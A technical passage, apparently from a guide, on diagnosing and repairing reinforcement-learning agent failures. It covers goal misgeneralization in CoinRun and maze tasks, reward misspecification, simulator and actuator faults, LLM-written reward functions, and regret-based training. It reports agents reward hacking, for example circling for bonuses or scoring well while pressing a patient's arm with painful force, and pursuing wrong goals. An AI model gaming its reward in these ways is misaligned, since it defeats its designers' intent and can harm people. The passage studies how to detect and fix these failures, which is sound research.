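| Dies or gets stuck | 0 | It lost its capability in the new situation |
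| Runs past the coin to the end | 0 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Runs past the coin to the end, under a reward that pays 10 for touching the wall | 10 | Reward misspecification |

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it occasionally. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin still had some influence on it.

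In training, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned 10 in exactly the same episodes, so the reward never favoured one over the other. Another 200 million steps on the same kind of level would have added no evidence. The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the one feature that mattered. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. (Some training methods look for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible return, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found them more robust to this failure than random variation.)

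Improving an agent's skills can make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a better world model helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

#### Mazes, keys and chests

In a second task, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large. So an agent can learn the wrong goal even when some of its training contradicts that goal.

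In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The agent could not have learned from training whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted lines.

It is hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find either one object or two objects in order. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither. Recording "neither" helps distinguish lost capability from a changed goal. In 89.73 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose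 more often, so most preferences were consistent. But shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the gem result, so a tester should vary each feature separately.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If an agent was trained in several stages, the goal behind a failure may therefore come from a reward that the developers stopped using long ago. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the results for individual agents are less certain than the overall pattern.

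In Langosco and colleagues' last task, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes, where the ratio was reversed, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

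#### Checking a guess about the goal

"Run to the right" was only a guess about what the CoinRun agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its network's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, so a tester relying on those estimates would have inferred the wrong goal.

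### Telling a changed goal from a lost skill or a bad reward

Low return under the written reward is not enough to tell whether an agent has lost its skill or changed its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated around the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received.

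Shah and colleagues provisionally define an agent as having a capability in a new setting if it can show that capability after little further training compared with learning from scratch. A tester can apply this definition by briefly training the failed agent on levels with the coin in random places and training a new agent on the same levels. If the failed agent succeeds much sooner, it already had the skill and needed only to learn what to use it for.

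Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test on a 20-by-20 grid. They compared how well a path was explained by the agent heading for a particular square and by the agent following a fixed rule for reacting to the cell in front of it. The test gave a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7 percent to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the example is cleaner than most real failures. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

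The earlier test of the reward, which scores the failed episode with the written reward, also distinguishes a changed goal from a misspecified reward. In CoinRun, running past the coin earns 0 when 10 is available, so the reward was right in that scenario, but the agent had not learned it from the training situations. In CoastRunners, the reward was wrong because circling earned more than finishing.

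A drop in return between training and test is weaker evidence. The key-collecting agent earned much less in the test than in training, but the two kinds of maze may differ in how many chests it can open. Its discount factor was 0.999, so opening a chest 100 steps late reduces that chest's discounted value by only 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If the agent opens every chest in the end, a detour doesn't change its undiscounted return, so the tester would have to look at the path to see it.

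### Where the boundaries blur

The CoinRun agent was under-trained by the definition used here, which includes too little variety in training. But goal misgeneralization is a more useful diagnosis for a developer deciding what to add, because it means that the agent's skills are intact and that it needs situations in which the two goals lead to different places.

Training for longer can mean running more episodes or longer ones, and the difference mattered for an agent described by Shah and colleagues. The agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes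 behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Longer episodes fixed the failure because they included time without monsters, while more 25-step episodes would have included very little.

Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification requires knowing what the written reward would be in the new scenario. A program computes this for CoinRun, but someone has to guess when the reward is based on human ratings. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on such ratings, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the raters would have preferred a refusal, this was goal misgeneralization. But their instructions put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have rewarded the answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues don't decide which explanation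 is correct.

The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that when the test is very different from training, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it. It suggests asking instead how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. If correcting a few of them would have been enough, the reward is the more likely cause.

The scoring test can find a fault in the reward that did not cause the failure, because a reward the agent never received cannot have shaped its behaviour. If a failure scores highly in a scenario unlike anything in training, the tester should check the training record for episodes that rewarded similar behaviour before concluding that the reward caused the failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a bad reward and too little training can also occur together.

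### Faults outside the reward and the training

#### Observations

An agent may lack information it needs, as some of the AIProbe agents did, or receive it late or in the wrong form. Bista lists typical symptoms. Out-of-date readings make a controller react late. A missing variable makes the controller unstable under conditions it can't detect. A policy that previously worked suddenly fails if a code change puts the inputs in a different order.

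To check whether a late or scrambled input caused a failure, the tester reruns the scenario with the correct values fed directly to the agent. If the agent now succeeds, neither the reward nor the training caused the failure. To check for a missing input, the tester builds two starting states that look identical to the agent but require different actions, such as a drone in still air and one in a crosswind. More training cannot teach an agent without memory to tell them apart at the first step. Retraining with the missing value included and everything else unchanged should confirm the cause.

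#### The simulator

A bug in the simulator can look like reward hacking, because the agent earns a high return by doing something impossible. Bista's examples include movement updates that run twice per step and message queues that keep their contents from one episode to the next. To expose such bugs, one can run simple hand-written policies, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad. If these policies also produce impossible results, the bug is in the simulator.

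A tester can catch a faulty reset by running the do-nothing policy twice in a row with the same seed. The two episodes should match exactly. If the second begins with messages left over from the first, the simulator needs repair, and any agent trained in it probably needs retraining.

#### End-of-episode signals

Many agents learn by moving their estimate of a situation's value towards a target:

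y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. Suppose a crash ends the episode and gives a reward of −10, and the network assigns a meaningless value of 50 to the state after it. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is −10. If the program omits d, the target becomes −10 + 0.99 × 50 = 39.5, and the agent learns that crashing is good. The reward is specified correctly, and more training reinforces the mistake.

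The opposite mistake can occur when a time limit cuts short a task that would otherwise continue. If balancing a pole earns 1 per step without end, continuing is worth 100. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending sets the target at 1. Bista mentions one symptom of faulty signals, which is that errors in the value estimates explode near the ends of episodes. The most direct test is to start one episode a step before a crash and another a step before the time limit, then compare the program's targets with these hand calculations.

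#### Actuators

A policy can choose the right action and the machine can carry out a different one. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define how to diagnose this during deployment. The tester has the policy π, a simulator χ and a record of observed states, Obs. A function gives a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the record is if the agent followed its policy and every action worked normally. A diagnosis problem arises when

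consistent(Obs, π, χ) ≤ T

for a chosen threshold T. The solution is an explanation of which actions failed. If the policy and environment are both deterministic and the record is complete, the tester looks up the policy's action in each state and asks the simulator what should have followed. The first mismatch points to the faulty action.

Faults that come and go are harder to find. If a motor fails on 10 percent of left turns, a test with 20 left turns has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of missing the fault. Random environments and missing observations make these faults even harder to find. Natan and colleagues provide recorded faulty runs from seven standard environments for testing diagnosis methods, but don't yet offer a method of their own.

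An agent with an actuator fault typically passes a scenario in simulation but fails the same one on the real machine. An inaccurate simulator or a bad sensor could also produce this mismatch. To isolate the cause, the tester switches the policy off, sends each command several times from the same position, and measures the result with a separate instrument. If only one command goes wrong, such as a left turn, the actuator is the likely cause. If every movement differs from the simulator in a similar way, the simulator probably needs correcting.

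Safety filters can cause similar confusion by replacing risky actions before the agent carries them out. In Bista's network example, a filter intervened 38 times, while a retrained controller needed only 9 interventions and met the delay target. Developers should log both the proposed and the executed action, because if the training program records only the proposal, the agent learns about actions that were never carried out.

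### A decision procedure

1. Confirm that the failure is avoidable and that it recurs from the same start.
2. If it happened on a real machine, replay the scenario in the simulator. If the states diverge, test the actuators, the sensors and the simulator's accuracy.
3. Run the hand-written policies, check the inputs and the end-of-episode targets, and compare proposed with executed actions. Repair any fault found here and retest before going further.
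4. Score the failed episode and a successful one from the same scenario with the written reward. If the failure scores at least as high, suspect the reward, and check that training paid for similar behaviour.
5. If the failure scores lower, run the agent in its training situations. If it falls well short of the best known return there, test for too few steps and too little exploration.
6. If it does well in training situations, change one feature of the failed scenario at a time. An agent that skilfully heads somewhere else has probably learned the wrong goal and needs training situations that separate that goal from the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or acts erratically has lost its capability and needs practice in a wider range of situations.
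7. Repair one cause, then run the same scenarios again. If the agent still fails, return to step 4, because the first fault may have hidden another.

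## Changing the reward after a diagnosis

Once the tests show that a failure comes from the written reward, the type of fault suggests how to change the reward. Most of the examples in the table are faults that Pan and colleagues deliberately added to their simulators.

| What the diagnosis found | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward gives the right considerations the wrong balance | Reweight a term | Raise the penalty for changing lanes |
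| A stand-in measurement differs from the goal | Replace the measurement | Use commuting time instead of average speed |
| The reward leaves out a place, a period or a consideration | Extend the reward | Measure speed along the whole road, not only near the junction |
| An intermediate step pays every time | Pay for it once | Reward only the first time the agent picks up the key |
| The reward is right but too rare to learn from | Add guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged | Pay for progress towards the goal and charge for moving away |

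A tester can calculate a new weight instead of guessing it. In the earlier example of the driver behind a slow car, pushing past had a return of 0.553 before any penalty, and waiting had a return of 0.370. The collision happens on step 30, so a penalty of p lowers the return by 0.99²⁹p, or 0.747p. A perfect learner will wait if p is more than (0.553 − 0.370) / 0.747 = 0.245. If the road never clears, waiting returns nothing and p has to exceed 0.74. If the goal is also closer, 20 steps beyond the collision instead of 30, p has to exceed 0.82, so the simulator's original penalty of 0.75 is too small. The weight has to be large enough for the scenario where the bad behaviour gains the most, which may not be the one that exposed the fault.

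Rewarding a milestone only once limits how much the agent can gain from it, but the reward can still cause the agent to take a detour. In the boat race with a prize of 10, finishing in three steps was worth 8.1. Suppose a target off the direct route gives a one-time reward of 3. If the boat reaches it on the second step and finishes on the fifth, the total is 0.9 × 3 + 0.9⁴ × 10 = 9.3, so a perfect learner takes the detour.

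### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, mentioned earlier because it leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged, adds guidance without this side effect. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The potential Φ(s) is a rough estimate of how promising a state is, and each move from s to s′ earns this extra reward:

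F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over an episode of T steps, nearly all of these payments cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the same result for single actions. Under the best policy, the value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

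A course with two buoys between the boat's start and the finish shows the difference from an ordinary bonus. The potential is 2 at the start, 4 at the first buoy, 6 at the second, and 0 at the finish. Moving from the start to the first buoy adds 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, and moving back adds 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2. The ordinary bonus adds 2 every time the boat reaches the first buoy.

| What the boat does | No guidance | Ordinary bonus | Potential-based |
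|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in three steps | 8.1 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Shuttles between the start and the first buoy for ever | 0 | 10.5 | −2.0 |

The ordinary bonus makes shuttling the better choice. With potentials, finishing is still ahead by 8.1, exactly as it was without guidance.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the final state's potential matters. Suppose the boat can hit a pier one step from the start, which ends the episode. Suppose also that the program assigns the pier a potential of 10 because it is near the finish line. Hitting the pier then returns 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, which is more than finishing returns.

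*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even an inaccurate potential keeps all policies in the same order, though a poor one can slow learning. Because the order doesn't change, shaping cannot correct a wrong objective. If circling is the best policy under the written reward, it is still the best policy after shaping. Potentials can still help an agent that explored too little.

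Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not potential-based can change the best policy in some environment. Later attempts to convert other bonuses into potential-based form have had mixed results. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method proposed in 2015 to convert any bonus, which other researchers showed in 2022 can still change the best policy. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) converted exploration bonuses by a different method. In the DoorKey grid, where unconverted bonuses can lead an agent to settle on a poor policy, their method prevented this.

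Designers can also update the potentials during training, but the shaping rewards cancel only if each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added. A program that mixes old and new potentials may break this rule. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience and reward normalisation among the features of modern training programs that can affect the guarantee.

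In practice, potential-based shaping may improve robustness more than learning speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid. Potentials hardly sped up learning, but they made the results much less sensitive to the size of each reward term.

### Letting a language model revise the reward

*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the source of the DoorKey and KeyCorridor results given earlier, automates the cycle of diagnosis and repair:

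1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, reads a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python.
2. An agent trains on that reward for a short probe run of 500 episodes (200 for simulated robots).
3. If the agent succeeds in at least 95 percent of episodes, revision stops. Otherwise, a program checks the results against fixed alarm thresholds.
4. The language model gets its old code, the results and any warnings, and rewrites the function.
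5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch on the final version, for 3,000 episodes in the grid worlds.

| Alarm | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, improving by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

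The generated rewards failed in two common ways. In reward flooding, small rewards at every step added up to more than the reward for the task itself. In the other, the language model made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions. Rewards too weak to guide the agent were rarer.

One generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 paid 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The payment looks tiny next to a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but the goal ends the episode. Suppose the agent walks around a small square, taking two forward steps for each turn. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, doing this for ever is worth

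0.02 × (1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99³) = 1.34

Even with a time limit, circling earns more reward than stepping onto the goal when about 140 or more steps remain. A one-time reward for picking up the key would avoid this problem.

In one run on the same grid, the first reward function gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each, but it also gave 0.01 per step for holding the key. The agent succeeded 29 percent of the time in the probe. The language model then removed the holding bonus and added a reward for getting further across the grid, and success rose to 67 percent. Larger milestone rewards and more exploration bonuses raised it to 78 percent. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for standing still too long. An agent trained on it reached 99 percent, though part of that gain may come from training for six times as many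 episodes as in a probe.

#### Which part of the feedback helped

The researchers removed parts of the feedback to test whether the diagnosis caused the improvement. In one version, they kept a fixed list of common failure types but left out the warnings about the current reward. In another, they gave only the success rate and mean reward and asked for a better reward function.

| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
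|---|---|---|
| Results, list of failure types and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for most of the improvement. The extra benefit of the warnings is not statistically significant on either task. On DoorKey, nearly all of the 10-point gap comes from one of the ten seeds, where the agent reached 100 percent with warnings and 1 percent without them.

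Some warnings may have done harm. Turning off the reward-hacking alarm raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 percent. The alarm can be false because its threshold depends on the size of the bonuses. If the key and the door give bonuses of 0.5 each, an agent that has learned to open the door but not yet to reach the goal earns 1.0 with no successes, so it meets the condition for reward hacking even though it is making progress. However, the comparison with and without this alarm used only three seeds. In the same experiment, success fell from 71 to 18 percent when the researchers turned off the plateau alarm, even though that alarm could never trigger in a 500-episode probe. Chance alone can therefore produce differences larger than the apparent gain from turning off the reward-hacking alarm.

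In the strictest test, the language model got a full description of the environment and the list of failure types before it wrote its first reward. The researchers compared that reward with the revised one for three language models on two tasks. The average effect of revising ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

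That doesn't show that revision is useless. With Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision raised average success from 84.2 to 99.9 percent, with four seeds improving and six unchanged. The test used only the seeds that changed, and four changes have a one-in-eight probability of all going the same way by chance, so the result could not have been significant however large the gains. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost no room to improve on DoorKey, where its first rewards already gave 99.5 percent success.

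The alarms failed completely on the simulated runners HalfCheetah and Hopper, which earn reward for moving forward. Their tasks have no success condition. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero alongside a mean reward of about 2,000, and it reported reward hacking every time. In response, the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

An alarm that compares reward with success needs a real measure of success. The researchers replaced this one with checks on whether the return was falling or flat during the probe. The false warnings stopped, but the revised rewards still did no better than first attempts. For Hopper, longer training had already worked better.

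### Searching by score

Other systems spend less effort on explaining failures and more on trying many rewards. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulator and asked for 16 reward functions. They trained an agent on each, kept the reward whose agent scored best on the task, and asked for 16 variations of it. They trained 80 agents over five rounds, and ran this whole search five times per task.

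GPT-4 also received a summary of how each term in the best reward had changed during training. A term that stayed near zero, for example, might need a different scale. Without this summary, the average score fell by 28.6 percent. The feedback included some diagnostic evidence but did not identify a cause. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

Newer systems mostly change how the search works:

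- *RF-Agent* (2026) keeps a tree of earlier rewards and their results, so it can return to a promising branch.
- *EvoNav* (2026) rejects poor rewards for robot navigation with cheap checks before training any agent in full.
- Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, give language models separate jobs, which are proposing unusual rewards, making cautious changes and combining the best ones.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) implemented 14 reward-design methods in one program. Twelve of them train agents and use the results as feedback, and eight of those rank rewards by the benchmark's own score. The researchers also tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and showing the language model the last four turns of its history. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. That may be enough when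 a term has the wrong weight, but it won't add a term for something the reward leaves out.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* also compared its method with a small search that used the same number of language-model calls and training episodes but gave no named warnings. The search averaged 98.4 percent on DoorKey and 61.7 percent on KeyCorridor, while diagnosis averaged 94.6 and 46.5 percent. Neither difference was significant. A search is therefore a reasonable alternative to an automatic diagnosis when agents take little compute to train.

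A different weakness of the search is that a score used to choose the reward is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good. A tester who searches by score therefore needs a second measure that the search doesn't use. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of the trained agents. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place could score about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

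### Learning a correction from comparisons

When designers can recognise a bad episode but cannot write down what is wrong with it, they can learn the repair from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and train a neural network to add a correction g:

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

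In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, which can be crude as long as it behaves differently from the agent. A network learns a correction to the reward that makes it match the person's choices.

Usually many different corrections would make the reward rank a pair of episodes correctly. In the earlier example with a movement bonus of 0.5, circling earned 50 and arriving earned 20. The network could raise the return for arriving by more than 30 or lower the return for circling by more than 30. The method favours lowering the reward for the bad episode, and it discourages any correction where the written reward already ranked the pair correctly. The preference for lowering rewards suits loopholes, where the written reward for some behaviour is typically too high.

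Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tomato-watering grid and on simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. On all four tasks, the repaired reward produced agents that did better than the reference policy. After the first round of comparisons, no rival method significantly outperformed theirs. But a program made the comparisons using the true reward, and real people would probably be less consistent. Each result also comes from only three seeds.

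### Retesting the patched reward

Changing the reward can fix the original failure and create another. Suppose the circling car's designers replace its movement bonus with a penalty of 0.6 per step but keep the rewards of 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing.

| Episode | Bonus of 0.5 for moving | Charge of 0.6 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 20 steps | 20 | −2 |
| Stays parked for 100 steps | 0 | −60 |
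| Circles for 100 steps | 50 | −60 |
| Crashes after 10 steps | −45 | −56 |

Arriving is now the best option, so a perfect learner would stop circling. But a car that hasn't yet found its destination loses less by crashing than by staying parked. A tester who checks only for circling would approve this reward. Testers can find the new problem by scoring the same list of episodes after every edit to the reward, before any training. A penalty of 0.5 or less would avoid the problem.

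Programmers rerun tests for old bugs after every change to their code. This is called regression testing, and changes to a reward need it too. The tester should keep each scenario that exposed a failure, along with its starting state, seed and oracle, and run it on every later agent. If the failure was intermittent, like the motor fault described earlier, one pass is weak evidence that it is fixed, so the tester should repeat the scenario many times.

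The designers also need scenarios that they haven't used while editing the reward. Some should resemble the old failures, to show whether the repair works beyond the cases that prompted it, and others should be ordinary situations that the old agent handled well. The tester should also run a new search for failures against the new agent, since its weaknesses may lie elsewhere, and compare the old and new agents on the performance measure rather than on their returns under the written reward.

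*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took a similar precaution with its search method. The researchers developed the method on four robot tasks, trying 24 configurations, and then compared it with earlier methods on 21 tasks. The method and a variant of it ranked first and second, and still did when the researchers excluded every task used in development.

When designers retest a repaired reward, they should also train agents for longer than they did during the repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that new agents with different seeds could learn reliably from their repaired rewards. With longer training, the traffic and pandemic agents did as well as before or better, but the insulin agent eventually got worse, even though its reward had passed at the training length used during the repair.

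Finally, the tester should train one agent from scratch on the new reward and continue training the old agent on it. Their results can differ, and the difference helps show what changing the reward has achieved.

| Agent trained from scratch | Old agent trained further | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The repair works in these scenarios |
| Passes | Fails | The reward is sound, but the old agent explores too little to give up its habit |
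| Fails | Passes | The new reward depends on skills that the agent learned under the old one |
| Fails | Fails | The reward is still wrong, or the failure has another cause |

If only the old agent passes, the developers may be able to use it, but the reward may fail to train a new agent, as happened with the learned rewards that McKinney and colleagues tested.

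## Changing the training after a diagnosis

If developers diagnose insufficient training rather than a misspecified reward, they can start some training episodes from the scenarios where the agent failed. They have to decide how long before the failure to start each episode, how to mix failures with ordinary situations, and which failures to reserve for testing.

### Practising from the point of failure

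Suppose a simulated spacecraft crashes, and the tester rewinds the episode to three earlier moments.

| Time before the crash | Can a planner still land? | How often the agent lands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | No | 0% |
| 3 seconds | Yes | 5% |
| 6 seconds | Yes | 50% |

Practice should begin at six seconds, where the agent gets a useful mixture of successes and failures. Once it lands most of the time from there, the start can move to three seconds. Starting at one second would only penalise the agent for a crash it can no longer avoid.

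Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, tried this kind of practice on Lunar Lander. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so it should never make the craft land less often. They looked for starting states that broke this rule. Because the engines behave somewhat randomly, the program played both starts in each pair with the same ten seeds, and recorded a bug if the agent won fewer games from the easier start, the one with lower ground.

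In their guided training, the program tested the current agent after every five rounds of collecting experience and added any buggy states to a pool. Later episodes began either from an ordinary random start or from a state in the pool, and the share from the pool grew as training went on. The program favoured recently found bugs but kept some older ones so that the agent would not forget them.

Christakis and colleagues ran normal and guided training ten times each. From every run they picked out the agent with the fewest bugs and the agent with the highest reward. These are the averages over the ten runs:

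| | Bugs, normal | Bugs, guided | Reward, normal | Reward, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the fewest bugs | 16.7 | 10.9 | 176.6 | 192.7 |
| Agent with the highest reward | 22.7 | 18.4 | 206.7 | 229.1 |

Guided training gave a lower minimum number of bugs in eight of the ten pairs of runs and the same number in the other two. It also gave a higher maximum reward in nine pairs, so the practice did not reduce the agent's ordinary skill. The minimum makes an agent look better than it is, though, because the lowest of many bug counts is partly luck. The bugs were also of the same kind as those in the pool, so the result does not show that the agent got better at avoiding other kinds of crash.

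### How much of the training failures should take up

Training on too many difficult starts can make an agent worse at its ordinary work. Suppose a delivery robot can't tell wet floors from dry ones. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry floor and −40 on a wet one, while driving slowly earns 8 on either. If 1 percent of floors are wet, driving fast is better because it averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5. If the developers make half of the training floors wet, driving fast averages −15, and a perfect learner drives slowly everywhere. Driving slowly becomes the better choice when more than 4 percent of training floors are wet.

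Giving the robot a moisture sensor removes the conflict, because the robot can then learn different speeds for wet and dry floors. Otherwise, the developers can weight each episode by p/q, the correction used earlier to estimate failure rates. The robot still meets many wet floors, but they influence its policy only in proportion to how common they really are. If the developers think −40 is too small a penalty for slipping, they should change the reward instead of distorting the mix of floors.

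An agent can also lose a skill because it stops practising it. In the key-and-chest mazes of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents that trained only on mazes with many keys and few chests did worse in the usual mazes, which have few keys and many chests. Corrected mistakes can return in the same way. If a pool of failures has room only for the newest ones, the agent may relearn an old mistake while it corrects a new one. Reserving a fixed share of training episodes for old failures reduces this risk, and rerunning the old scenarios after each round of training shows whether it has worked.

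### Letting regret choose the levels

Instead of collecting failures by hand, developers can have a program look for useful practice throughout training. In regret-based environment design, the program favours levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. Here are four invented mazes in which a mouse earns 1 for reaching cheese, slightly discounted for each step it takes:

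| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the usual corner, nearby | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Cheese in the usual corner, far away | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Cheese moved out of the corner | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that looked for the lowest return would choose the last maze, where no agent can succeed. If it looked for the highest regret instead, it would choose the third maze, which is solvable but which the agent hasn't learned to solve.

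*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured this difference by also running a version that selected levels for low return. Unsolvable mazes filled about 80 percent of that version's collection in most settings, and its agents failed even in ordinary mazes. The versions that used regret quickly discarded unsolvable mazes.

The study tested two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay works like this:

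1. The program generates a batch of random levels, runs the agent on them and estimates its regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a buffer of 4,096.
3. In about a third of the cycles, the agent trains on levels from the buffer, and the program updates their regret.
4. As the agent masters a level, its regret falls and other levels replace it.

The other method, ACCEL, adds a step that makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It keeps the changed levels that also have high regret. One useful level can therefore produce many similar ones, which prioritized replay gets only if the generator happens to produce them.

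#### What the theory guarantees

The study examines whether regret-based training can prevent goal misgeneralization. The correct and wrong goals lead to different behaviour only in some levels, such as mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return by more than C in each of them.

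Ordinary training maximises the average return and in practice stops some distance ε short of the best possible average. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can still count as well trained, and it will lose more than βC in deployment. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, for example, ignoring the cheese lowers the training average by at most 0.01, so training may never correct this. If β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.72 in deployment.

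Minimax regret training instead minimizes the agent's worst regret. The second theorem states that a policy within ε of the best by this standard also comes within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. This holds because the generator could have chosen the deployment mixture during training, so the agent's regret on that mixture can't exceed its worst regret, which is at most ε.

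This guarantee depends on training the agent to come within 0.02 of the best return in every level, which is harder than doing so on average. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole level, that the generator can produce the situations the agent will meet, and that the reward is correct in those situations.

#### What happened in the mazes

The experiments used three tasks on 13-by-13 grids. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish without the cheese ended the episode. The third was the key-and-chest task. The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the trained agents only on separating levels.

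With ordinary random levels, the agents needed about 10 percent separating levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 percent in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough to make the failure much rarer, so developers can't assume that a share that works in one task will work in another. Every regret-based method learned the right goal in the corner task with 1 percent separating levels. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share tested, down to 1 in 100,000, but only when it was given the exact best return for each level.

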